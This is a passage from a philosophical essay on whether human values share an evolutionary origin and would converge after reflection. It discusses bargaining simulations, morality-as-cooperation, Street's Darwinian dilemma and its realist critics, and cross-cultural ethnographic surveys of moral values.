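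Skyrms therefore considers a large population in which people meet at random and successful strategies spread. If everyone claims 60%, they all get nothing, so a newcomer who claims 30% does better. If everyone claims 30%, a newcomer who claims 40% does better. But if everyone claims half, a newcomer who claims more gets nothing, and one who claims less gets less than half.

A mixed population can also be stable. Suppose half the people claim one third of the cake and the other half claim two thirds. The modest half always get their third. The greedy half get two thirds when they meet a modest person and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average one third. A newcomer who claims half succeeds only against modest people and averages one quarter. Fair claims therefore can't spread, even though the greedy and modest people waste a third of the cake.

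In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated a population dividing ten dimes, starting from 100,000 random mixtures of strategies. Equal shares took over in 62,209 runs. A mixture of people claiming four and six dimes took over in 27,469, and the rest ended in more unequal mixtures. With smaller or larger coins, equal shares took over in 57% to 63% of runs.

The result was very different when people bargained only with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms simulated 10,000 people on a square grid, where each person played against the eight people around them and then copied the most successful. Equal shares took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. Someone surrounded by people who claim five dimes earns 40 from eight games. Someone who claims six at the edge of such a group faces three people who claim five, so she can earn at most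 30 from the other five games. Neighbours therefore copy the people who claim five, and the group grows. When the simulation drew new "neighbours" at random in each generation, equal shares took over in only about 69% of runs, so the higher rate depended on people keeping the same neighbours.

Skyrms had found that a slight tendency for people to meet others with the same strategy was enough to make equal shares almost certain. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, people who follow a strategy that 30% of the population uses meet each other 44% of the time. But D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny questioned why everyone should have this tendency in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (1998). Fair people gain by meeting each other, but greedy people gain by avoiding each other, and modest people get their third whoever they meet. When only fair people sought their own kind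 in the simulation, the mixture of greedy and modest people became a possible outcome again. When greedy people also avoided each other, the range of starting points that led to this mixture grew by about 67%.

Equal shares therefore evolve easily if people copy their neighbours and deal mainly with them, which is plausible for small communities. They evolve less reliably if people choose their partners strategically. Even in the favourable case, the model explains only a habit of demanding half when two people have equal claims. It doesn't show what is fair when one of them baked the cake or is much hungrier, and people's ideas of justice cover these cases too.

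### Morality as cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) see these mechanisms as part of a larger pattern. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, they argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. Our ancestors lived in social groups for about 50 million years, including about 2 million as hunter-gatherers who depended heavily on working together, so such solutions had plenty of time to evolve. Their theory, morality-as-cooperation, covers seven types of cooperation, each corresponding to a type of moral value.

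| Problem | Cooperative solution | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| How to treat relatives | Help them | Family duty |
| How to act together for mutual benefit | Form alliances and follow local conventions | Group loyalty |
| How to stop people taking without giving | Return favours and injuries | Reciprocity |
| How to settle a conflict without a costly fight | Display strength or skill | Bravery |
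| How to respond to a stronger rival | Defer | Respect |
| How to share something that both sides want | Divide it or compromise | Fairness |
| How to avoid fighting over what someone already holds | Leave it with them | Property rights |

Bravery and deference count as forms of cooperation because together they can settle a conflict without a fight. When two stags compare their strength by roaring, both gain if the weaker one leaves before they fight. Fairness also depends on strength, since people divide things equally when they have equal bargaining power. The economist Herbert Gintis, in a comment on the article, suggests that lethal weapons made early humans' bargaining power more equal. Once any man could kill any other who was asleep, a leader could no longer rely on physical strength and had to persuade people.

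In a study of 60 societies, Curry and colleagues found that people praised these kinds of behaviour almost without exception. They think one criterion lies behind all seven values: "Does this behavior promote cooperation?" On their account, cooperative behaviour is bad only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Uncooperative behaviour can be good if it serves that larger cooperation, as when an employee disobeys her boss to report a crime.

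This criterion is as short as Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, but it isn't clear that anyone could use it to decide what to do. We would first need a way to tell which of two kinds of cooperation is larger. The philosopher David Wong suspects that the concept of cooperation is too broad and indeterminate to identify the most appropriate kind for each set of conditions.

The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban raise a different problem. Most people think it would be wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five people seems to be the larger act of cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that selection gave people rules that usually promoted cooperation, not the ability to calculate what would promote it most. This explains the judgement well, but it means that the criterion of cooperation didn't generate it. People have several rules with a common origin, and those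 rules can conflict with the criterion. The theory may therefore give a compact explanation of how our moral values arose without showing that the values themselves are compact. In Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument, too, a single process produced many separate drives.

The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that people moralise much that has little to do with cooperation. People everywhere care about what happens to the dead, and those outraged by bestiality are surely not worried that the offender is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues suggest that people may despise bestiality because it is a sign that someone can't attract a mate, which would make it a failure to display a desirable trait. That explanation seems strained. If the theory can connect any taboo to one of its seven types of cooperation after the fact, such taboos aren't evidence for or against it.

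The theory also covers only part of what people value, because it is about morality. Wong points out that a worthwhile life may include the beauty of a well-performed ritual. Curry and colleagues agree that people have many goals that are not cooperative and therefore, in their view, not moral. Much of Frankena's list, including knowledge and the experience of art, consists of such goals.

### Several foundations, or perceived harm

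In moral foundations theory, which the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and others, the common core is a set of evolved sensitivities. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each evolved in response to a different problem, such as protecting children (care) or avoiding disease (purity). Experience then revises what evolution provides, so people in different cultures may be sensitive to the same five things but to very different degrees.

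The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think moral judgement is more unified than this. According to their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act by comparing it with a simple template, in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the worse the act seems. The harm need only be perceived, so someone who thinks blasphemy damages the soul, or angers a god who will punish the village, condemns it as harmful even if others see no victim.

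Suppose a hermit's dog dies and he secretly eats it. According to moral foundations theory, people with a strong sense of purity may condemn him even if they are sure he has harmed nobody. The theory of dyadic morality implies that people who condemn him perceive some harm, perhaps to his character or to the dog's memory. Morality-as-cooperation predicts that disgust will become moral condemnation only when it helps solve a problem of cooperation, and the hermit has nobody to cooperate with.

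People do often condemn such acts while saying that nobody was hurt, which seems to support moral foundations theory. But what people say may not reveal what they perceive. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported in 2014 that people tend to see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs. People might see a victim, though, only because they have already judged the act wrong. A better test would change how harmful an act seems while keeping it equally disgusting, then do the reverse, and compare how much each change affects moral judgement.

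We can test dyadic morality against morality-as-cooperation by looking at harm that people approve of. Bloom thinks hitting someone is a basic moral violation everywhere. Curry and colleagues deny that harm is basic, because people condemn an unprovoked attack but accept self-defence and punishment. They think cooperation explains the difference. Gray and Schein could answer that an attacker seems less like a vulnerable victim, and so fits the template less well. To separate the theories, we would need cases in which punishment clearly helps people cooperate but hurts someone who seems vulnerable.

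The theories also predict different patterns in how people's values vary. If morality-as-cooperation is right, values should vary along seven separate dimensions, so knowing how much someone cares about family should tell us little about how much they admire bravery. Curry and colleagues say that questionnaire results support their seven dimensions. Moral foundations theory has no separate dimensions for family, reciprocity, bravery or property, while morality-as-cooperation has none for care or purity. If dyadic morality is right, a single dimension, perceived harm, should account for most moral judgements.

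Parts of morality-as-cooperation and dyadic morality could both be true. Morality-as-cooperation is mainly about what moral judgement evolved to do, while dyadic morality is about what happens in people's minds when they make moral judgements. Natural selection could have solved several problems of cooperation by making people sensitive to harm.

Of the three, dyadic morality would offer the best prospect of convergence. If all condemnation rests on perceived harm, many moral disagreements are partly about facts, such as whether souls exist or whether fish feel pain, and better information could reduce them. But people would also have to agree on what harm is. Someone who regards dishonour as a harm in itself need not change her mind when she learns that nobody has suffered from it. If moral foundations theory is right, people may share all five sensitivities and still have no common way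 to weigh them, much like people who share Ross's list of duties.

### How culture can unite and divide

Two societies can have the same norms without having inherited them from common ancestors. In the cake game, successful strategies may spread because people who use them have more children, or equally because other people copy them. Many communities have discovered that taking turns prevents quarrels, and that letting one person cut and the other choose makes the pieces fair. Similar problems can lead to similar norms, just as unrelated animals evolve similar wings. So the fact that a norm is widespread isn't good evidence that it is innate.

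D'Arms and colleagues distinguish two senses of cultural evolution. In the strict sense, people pass on behaviour by teaching and imitation. In a looser sense, some ideas gain more acceptance than others, which may happen because people find them convincing when they think about them. The difference matters for convergence because agreement that comes from copying successful neighbours tells us little about what people would think after reflection. But if people in many places considered the alternatives and found the same norm more convincing, that is some evidence that others would too.

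Culture can also turn shared capacities into different values. All humans can learn a language, but speakers of different languages often can't understand each other, and conventions of greeting or mourning vary in a similar way. In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) models how people's deepest aims can diverge like this. He assumes that all humans are born with certain basic values, including food, freedom from pain and the esteem of others. In his model, each person then looks for a general aim that tends to satisfy these values in the situations they expect to face.

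In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great chooses between conquest, philosophy and a life of luxury. The first three columns of figures give the chance that each aim will lead to something he basically values. The last two average these chances for a man who divides his time equally between the three places, and for one who spends 90% of it in the palace and 5% in each of the other two.

| Aim | Battlefield | Palace | Public square | Equal time in each | 90% in the palace |
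|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

If both men initially find the three aims equally attractive, the first will choose conquest and the second luxury, even though they have the same basic values and the same beliefs about what each aim brings in each place.

Up to this point, the two men might still converge, since each would choose differently in the other's circumstances. But Rigoli also thinks people turn means into ends. Once Alexander has chosen conquest for the esteem it brings, he pursues it for its own sake, even in the palace, where drinking would please him more. If he learned that conquest no longer brought him esteem, he might not give it up. This would help explain how people with the same nature come to have different intrinsic values, and why new information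 might not make those values converge.

### Ranking, outsiders and revenge

Even if every human value had the same function, people could still disagree about what to do when values conflict. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian philosopher, thought that a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with following his father. Both recognised duties to family and to justice, but they ranked them differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies also differ in whether they put family before the group. They expect these rankings to depend on which kinds of cooperation are most useful in each place. That may explain a society's ranking, but people with different rankings could accept the explanation and still keep their own.

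The evolutionary mechanisms also favour some people over others. Hamilton's rule covers relatives. Reciprocity covers people who can return a favour and whom we are likely to meet again, which leaves out animals, people in distant countries and future generations. Even people who deal with each other every day may not treat each other as equals. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, surveys models in which people divide a resource of 10 and belong to one of two groups, green or yellow. The labels mean nothing, but people can see them and treat the two groups differently.

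In these models, people may share equally within their own color but unequally across colors, with greens claiming 7 and yellows only 3. A yellow who claimed 5 from a green would get nothing, because the claims would add up to 12. This arrangement is more stable than the mixture of greedy and modest people in the original cake game, because everyone can tell from the labels how much to claim and none of the resource is wasted. In an early model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young, the two groups most often came to share equally, but the two unequal arrangements also appeared regularly.

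O'Connor argues that this helps explain why racial and gender inequality are so common in societies that also value fairness. She adds that the simple models leave out coercion. The philosopher Charles Mills described a "racial contract" among white people that excluded everyone else, and the colonialism and slavery he had in mind did not involve free bargaining.

The same mechanisms can produce hostility as well as indifference. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate because they expect others to retaliate if they cheat, so selection for cooperation can also be selection for a desire for revenge. Retaliation is hard to stop. If two people follow tit for tat and one cheats by mistake, they will take turns cheating each other until one of them makes another mistake or changes the rule. Families in a blood feud are in a similar position, since each sees the other's last killing as an injury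 it must repay.

Curry and colleagues accept this. Their examples of cooperative behaviour include avenging a relative's death and going to war to defend one's group, and they expect people to regard some harm to rival groups as morally neutral. If they are right, gratitude, vengefulness, kindness to neighbours and suspicion of strangers are equally old parts of human nature. Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight. Curry and colleagues call such views outliers and suggest that attempts to invent new morals may fail because they don't lead to stable cooperation. But a stable rule can also be cruel, as in the greens' treatment of the yellows. Gratitude and feuding have the same evolutionary origin, so anyone who wants to keep the first and give up the second needs a reason other than that origin.

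## The view that values are contingent and have no common destination

Someone who wants to keep gratitude and give up feuding will judge both by her other values, such as peace, but those values have causes too. If she had belonged to another species, or perhaps just another culture, she might have started from different commitments and reached a different conclusion after reflection. Some philosophers therefore doubt that all reflective people would converge on any set of values.

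### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) raises this doubt against realism about all value, moral or not. Realists hold that Hitler would have been morally depraved even if everyone, on reflection, admired him.

The argument starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have a reason to do what helps them survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return kindness. We can imagine creatures who thought the opposite, but they would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that help from another chimpanzee calls for help in return.

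Street thinks that natural selection shaped our unreflective feelings that something is called for, but she doesn't claim that we inherit moral principles. She thinks these feelings influence our considered judgements, although we can reject them. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only when it was useful to the community. Street admits that such evolutionary claims are speculative, so she makes her argument conditional on their being roughly right.

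A realist has to explain how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, most of what we value is probably mistaken, since selection could have led us to those truths only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may answer that we can correct our course by reflection. But reflection tests some evaluative commitments against others, so if selection distorted nearly all of them, we would mostly be testing distorted commitments against other distorted ones.

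Selection may instead have favoured people who could recognise the truth about value. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account. On that account, evaluative judgements helped our ancestors because they linked circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling one's hand away. For example, people who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore had more descendants.

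Street thinks the adaptive link account is the better scientific explanation. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent truths about value. It is also clearer. We can see why caring for children leads to more descendants, but not why grasping an independent truth would, since such a truth, unlike an obstacle or a predator, can't injure people who fail to notice it. The account also explains more. It easily explains why humans tend to favour their own group, whereas a realist who believes, as many people now do, that outsiders deserve equal treatment can't say the tendency arose because humans recognised that outsiders matter less.

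Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed. Tracking is most plausible if moral facts are ordinary natural facts. If being good consisted in promoting cooperation, for example, selection could favour people who noticed what was good. Street objects that we would still have to rely on our evolved judgements to work out that goodness consists in this and not in something else. A naturalist could avoid this problem by saying that our own attitudes determine what goodness consists in, but would then give up the independence from our attitudes that Street's realist wanted.

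In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) argues that we mostly can't determine which metaethical theory is correct from the evolutionary origins of our judgements. Street partly agrees, saying that her dilemma isn't distinctly Darwinian. Any good explanation of our values that leaves out evaluative truth would create the same difficulty for realists, whether it mentioned genes, parents or schools. A realist therefore gains little by disputing the details of human evolution.

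### Reasons that depend on a standpoint

Street's own view, constructivism, holds that, contrary to realism, what is valuable depends on our attitudes, which selection and other causes gave us. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Street's definition, on which a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have it "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. Constructivism easily explains why broken bones are bad and why selection led us to think so. It also allows for mistakes. A man who thinks he should treat outsiders worse, but would give this up on reflection, is wrong by his own standards.

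The standard test case is the ideally coherent Caligula, a character invented by the American philosopher Allan Gibbard. Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the relevant facts, and never reasons badly. Constructivism seems to imply that he has most reason to torture people. It also seems to imply that someone whose values gave him no reason to save a drowning child would have no reason to do so, even if the rescue required no sacrifice.

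Street accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have such reasons, but thinks he would be very unlike any human being we know. Real tyrants usually want safety, admiration and love, so they may have reasons to be less cruel even by their own standards. The rest of us would still have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up. We could also go on calling his acts immoral, as long as we didn't mean that he himself has a reason to stop.

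The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that Caligula does have a reason to stop. On her view, anyone who treats her own aims as worth pursuing must value her capacity to choose aims, and must then value the same capacity in everyone else. If she is right, coherence requires some morality, and all coherent people would share at least a respect for one another. But Caligula can reply, without any obvious contradiction, that he values his capacity because it is his, as Sidgwick's egoist says about her happiness.

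Some strange characters are harder to make coherent than Caligula. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a reading on which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Unlike Caligula, he is then in conflict with his earlier self, which resembles a quarrel between two people more than a single set of odd values.

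Even if Street is right, humans could still converge. Her lion-like people would belong to a different species, while actual humans share an evolutionary history. If their starting points are similar enough, humans could reach the same values after reflection under constructivism, although coherent lion-like people would not share them. The conclusion that humans have no common destination requires a further claim about how much they differ from one another.

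### Emotion, culture and several moralities

The Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck argued for a version of this view in *Ethical Relativity* (1932). He thought that moral judgements come from feelings of approval and indignation, which people mistake for facts about the acts they judge. He accepted that many moral disagreements arise from different factual beliefs and would end if everyone knew the facts. But he thought that others come from differences in how widely and strongly people sympathise. A woman who cares about distant strangers and a man who cares only about his village may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is wrong to ignore a stranger's suffering.

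The American philosopher Jesse Prinz developed a similar view in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He holds that thinking stealing is wrong means being disposed to feel anger at thieves and guilt if one steals. He thinks evolved feelings are too unspecific to amount to a morality until a culture has trained them. Argument can correct a person's factual beliefs and expose inconsistencies, but it eventually reaches basic values for which she has no further reason. Prinz expects these basic values to differ between people from different cultures.

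The emotional theory alone doesn't establish that values are contingent and won't converge. Emotions respond to information, as when our anger at a reckless driver fades when we learn he was taking a child to hospital. Hume also based morality on feeling, yet he thought human nature made the relevant feelings universal. Prinz's relativism depends on the psychological and historical claim that culture changes people's feelings in ways reflection would not reverse.

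David Wong defends a more limited relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He thinks a morality must help people cooperate and help each of them lead a worthwhile life. Given what humans are like, many possible moralities would fail at this. An adequate one needs some norm of reciprocity, for example, and its justification to the people who live under it can't depend on falsehoods, as many defences of slavery did. But several moralities could meet these conditions. One might give priority to individual rights and another to the good of a community, and Wong doesn't think either must be mistaken.

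Wong also describes what he calls moral ambivalence. A person who comes to understand why reasonable people rank rights and community differently may become less confident that her own ranking is the only correct one. On this view, reflection would reduce moral disagreement, but people would still hold several different sets of values.

It isn't clear, though, why a morality has to serve the purposes Wong assigns it. If we choose those purposes because we value cooperation and worthwhile lives, someone who values conquest can reject them. If the purposes are part of what the word "morality" means, the conqueror can accept that he has no morality and carry on. Wong's conditions therefore give us good reason to expect agreement only among people who want to live together on terms they can all accept.

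### Realist replies

A debunking argument holds that a belief loses its support because its cause has no connection with its truth. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) tries to supply a connection. He thinks the hardest task for a realist is to explain why our beliefs about value match the independent truths. He proposes a pre-established harmony, in which the two match because a third factor explains both, even though neither affects the other. That factor is the value of survival. Evolution favoured evaluative beliefs that help us survive, and on Enoch's assumption that survival is good, those beliefs tend to be true.

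Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection gave our ancestors evaluative beliefs that helped them survive, such as the belief that they should feed their children. These beliefs tend to be true, because acting on them promotes something good. So selection could produce true beliefs about value even if it favored them only because they aided survival.

However, selection would lead us to think that survival is good whether or not it is. Enoch can reply that we can't defend any basic belief without relying on others, just as we can't check our eyesight without using our eyes. That is fair, but his method would vindicate the values of almost any creature. The lion-like people could assume that it is good to replace a rival's children with one's own, observe that selection gave them beliefs that promote this, and conclude that their values are largely true. Enoch shows that a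 realist who trusts her values can explain how she came to have true ones, but he gives much less help to someone unsure whether to trust them.

Street has compared the realist's confidence to that of someone who believes, with no evidence, that she has won a lottery. There are countless possible systems of value, so the chance that natural selection gave us the true one seems tiny. But we know that every lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how lotteries work, and we have no comparable reason to give every possible system of value the same probability. This is the problem of the priors again. A realist may reasonably begin with much more confidence that agony is bad than that purple things are a reason to scream, though she can't expect someone who begins with Caligula's priors to change his mind.

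In a 2012 article, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer gave another realist reply, defending only one principle, Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, against debunking. Natural selection can explain egoism and family loyalty without assuming that either is correct, but it would hardly favour people who gave the good of strangers equal weight. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we grasp this axiom by reason, an ability that evolved for other purposes and also lets us do advanced mathematics.

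Street had considered a similar proposal, that the ability to grasp truths about value is a by-product of some other ability. She finds it implausible that so specialised an ability arose by accident, just as it is implausible that the human eye did. The ability to do astrophysics is different, because it extends a basic ability to understand our surroundings, which selection favoured. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that benevolence requires only the general ability to notice that there is no relevant difference between oneself and others, but egoists deny that there is no such difference. Even if selection can't explain the belief in benevolence, religious teaching might, or a habit of equal treatment within a group that people later extended to outsiders.

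Guy Kahane raised a more serious problem for such selective arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). He worried that if we let them discredit some evaluative beliefs, we have no good way to stop them from discrediting the rest. Natural selection explains why we think pain is bad at least as well as it explains why we favour our children. Benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good, but if evolutionary explanations discredit our beliefs about what is good for people, we have nothing left to promote.

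A utilitarian may reply that we know pain is bad from feeling it. Street answers with another dilemma. Some patients report that after taking a drug they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation is still pain, it is hard to see why they have any reason to stop it. If it is no longer pain because they don't mind it, then the badness of pain depends on an attitude.

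Realists can accept this dependence. They can say that agony is bad because the sufferer hates it, and that this is true whatever anyone believes about value. So Street's second dilemma doesn't refute them, although they still have to explain how they know that what a creature hates is bad for it. They also have to get from "her agony is bad for her" to "I have a reason to relieve it", which benevolence requires.

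### Whether the argument undermines reasoning too

Selection also shaped how people form beliefs. We trust our eyes, expect the future to resemble the past and find "green" more natural than "grue", presumably because these habits helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If an evolutionary origin discredits norms about what to value, it may also discredit norms about what to believe. Debunkers would then have a problem, because their argument relies on norms about what to believe.

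The American philosopher Terence Cuneo gave the best-known argument for treating the two together in *The Normative Web* (2007). Its core is short:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts (facts about what people have reason to believe).
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo supports the first premise by arguing that epistemic facts have the same features that make people suspicious of moral facts. Moral reasons seem to apply to us regardless of what we want, and so do reasons for belief. A father may desperately want to think his son is innocent, but the evidence against his son still gives him reason to think otherwise. The two kinds of fact also overlap, as when a juror who ignores the evidence because she dislikes the defendant is both unreasonable and unfair.

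He defends the second premise by saying that arguing against epistemic facts is self-defeating. Someone who denies them can't give us a reason to agree with her, because on her view there are no such reasons. This is a powerful point in a debate, but it doesn't prove that epistemic facts exist. There might be none, even if nobody could have a reason to believe that.

Those who resist the comparison usually argue that selection rewards true beliefs about predators without rewarding true beliefs about goodness. Street makes this point to explain why her dilemma doesn't undermine ordinary factual beliefs. Suppose people avoid a forest because they think it has tigers. If it has none, they lose the food they could have gathered there, so the belief is useful only if it is true. But people who believe that their children matter will feed them and leave more descendants even if children don't matter.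 We therefore have to mention tigers to explain why selection favoured beliefs about them, but we can explain why it favoured concern for children without mentioning whether children matter.

This reply works well for beliefs about tigers, but Cuneo's argument is about reasons. Street's later article, *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), begins from the thought that we have reason to believe the next tiger we meet will eat meat, since every tiger we have met did. This thought combines the claim that past tigers make the prediction likely to be true with the claim that this likelihood gives us a reason to believe it. Selection would favour people who made accurate predictions, whether or not there was any independent truth about what they had reason to believe.

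Street therefore accepts much of the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion from Cuneo's. She thinks reasons for belief also depend on our attitudes, which many philosophers find much harder to accept than the same view about reasons for action. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a seminar handout, sets out her defence, which relies on an account of what belief is. It describes a man, Ben, who admits that the lack of water on the moon makes intelligent life there unlikely. But Ben counts only amusing considerations as reasons for belief, and he announces that there is intelligent life on the moon. Street argues that Ben doesn't really believe this, since believing something partly consists in treating evidence as counting for or against it.

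The handout objects that Ben may still have real beliefs about the norm. He could treat a respected philosopher's testimony as evidence about whether likelihood gives people reasons, and still conclude that it doesn't. People can then be wrong about the norm, as a realist would expect. *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) also argues that realists can resist both sides of Street's argument. Guardo argues that Street's position is inconsistent, because she has held that constructivism is true from every possible standpoint and her constructivism about reasons for belief rules this out.

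These objections make it doubtful that all reasons for belief depend on attitudes. Even if some do not, Street's account of belief would still help explain why reasoning converges. Someone who treated nothing as evidence about anything would hardly have beliefs, so believers share some standards simply because they are believers. But someone can want almost anything and still have wants, so if Korsgaard is wrong about Caligula, having values does not by itself give people any standards in common.

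People with very different values also need many of the same facts. A saint, a miser and Caligula all need to know where a nearby tiger is. The usefulness of true beliefs can't be the only source of reasons for belief, as *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* argues. If it were, we would have only a very weak reason to believe the truth about the size of a ball of dust, even with strong evidence. We could also have to ignore decisive evidence if one false belief would lead to many true ones later. Still, the usefulness of true beliefs helps explain why Caligula and the saint would reason about tigers in much the same way.

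The reply about predators is weakest on induction. The philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that creatures who make bad inductions have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". That is true of creatures who starved last year because they expected wholesome berries to become poisonous. But it doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Selection may have removed many creatures who expected green things to turn blue on dates that have passed, but we have to use induction to infer that someone who expects this to happen next year is wrong. So our preference for "green" rests partly on something we can't justify without assuming it, and the same may be true of our concern for our children.

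However, when next year comes, the woman will see that her emeralds are still green, and she will have to change her mind or choose a later date. Caligula will face no similar pressure to revise his values, because he can correctly predict every consequence of his cruelty and go on wanting the same things.

In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson says that two groups who draw a distinction differently may still disagree over whose is more natural. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, compares such groups to inquirers who treat different predicates as basic. He accepts that inquiry aims at the most natural language as well as at true statements, but objects that conclusions about what is good or what we should do, unlike scientific ones, lead to action. Two groups of scientists can translate each other's descriptions of a river and compare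 their predictions. If the groups use "good" differently, so that one calls it good to build a dam and the other calls it good to protect the salmon, they can learn from a translation why they disagree, but they will still have to decide whether to build the dam.

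## How much moral views differ across cultures

In 1690 John Locke wrote that there was scarcely a moral principle that some society didn't slight or condemn, a view closer to Prinz's than to Hume's. If he was right, people share few values now, and any convergence would have to come almost entirely from reflection.

Anthropologists' descriptions are the best place to look for a society that rejects a value altogether, because they cover so many societies. They are much less useful for finding out how much weight people give a value or whom they think it protects, so researchers have turned to experiments and questionnaires to answer those questions.

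### Looking for exceptions in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested Locke's claim by looking for societies that condemn any of the seven kinds of cooperation. They used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' accounts of particular societies). They chose 60 societies from six regions, each covered by at least 1,200 pages in the archive and studied by at least one trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. They collected 3,460 paragraphs, most about ethics and norms, from works published between 1704 and 2009, and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

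Only 761 paragraphs did. Some covered several behaviours, which gave 962 observations, and the behaviour counted as good in 961 of them. The last column of the table gives the coders' initial agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Behaviour | Good | Bad | Societies with evidence of approval | Initial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
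| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 78% | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 72% | 0.66 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 53% | 0.65 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% | 0.56 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 15% | 0.14 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 90% | 0.75 |

The exception comes from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs describe people in Chuuk as approving of respect for property, so Curry and colleagues conclude that admiration for toughness sometimes outweighs respect for property. That seems right, but it makes their theory harder to refute. Bloom asked in his comment what would count against the theory, and it is hard to think of anything that would if admired theft doesn't. Curry and colleagues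 replied that they had looked for societies without these values and hadn't found any.

On average, the paragraphs contained evidence of 4.4 of the seven values per society, with only one for the Somali and all seven for the Hokkien of Taiwan. The Somali may still hold the other six, since the ethnographers weren't trying to test this theory, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the values (the correlation was 0.43). But a lack of evidence doesn't show that a society approves of a value either. The evidence for fairness comes from 17 paragraphs about nine societies, and the survey doesn't show what people in the other 51 think about dividing a disputed resource.

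The coders also disagreed about what counted as fairness. Two of the authors coded every paragraph, and a third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 they had found relevant. Initial agreement was poor because the third coder included sharing of any kind, while the authors wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The three discussed their differences until they agreed on everything. They had disagreed only about whether paragraphs were relevant, not about whether they expressed approval or disapproval, so the main result holds, but the figure of 15% for fairness is much less secure.

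A larger problem is that the coding rules made approval easy to find. Any mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval, although an ethnographer might use either phrase to describe an arrangement without reporting what people thought of it. Some of the words also imply approval. Calling someone brave praises him, so a society that thought a warrior's charge was stupid probably wouldn't call it bravery.

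The categories were also very broad. Reciprocity included both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise, so two societies with opposite views about how to respond to an injury could both count as approving of reciprocity. Curry and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. Group loyalty included following local conventions, whatever they were. Property rights appeared in almost every society, but Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own what, and the things owned included other people. A society that allowed people to own slaves would have counted as valuing property in the same way as one that had abolished slavery.

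The survey also could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they settled conflicts between values. Curry and colleagues found 18 more passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, half of them about family and group, but these were too few to show how societies rank the two.

The article cautiously concludes that the seven behaviours are "plausible candidates for universal moral rules". In a World Economic Forum article (2019), Curry went further and said that everyone everywhere shares a common moral code. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that societies rarely condemn any of these broad kinds of behaviour as such. Even that makes Locke's claim look badly exaggerated.

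### A machine reading of 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) compiled lists of words and phrases for each value, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fairness, and used a computer to count how often these occurred in 9,653 paragraphs about 256 societies. They again found signs of most of the seven values in most societies, with only small differences between regions and between hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers.

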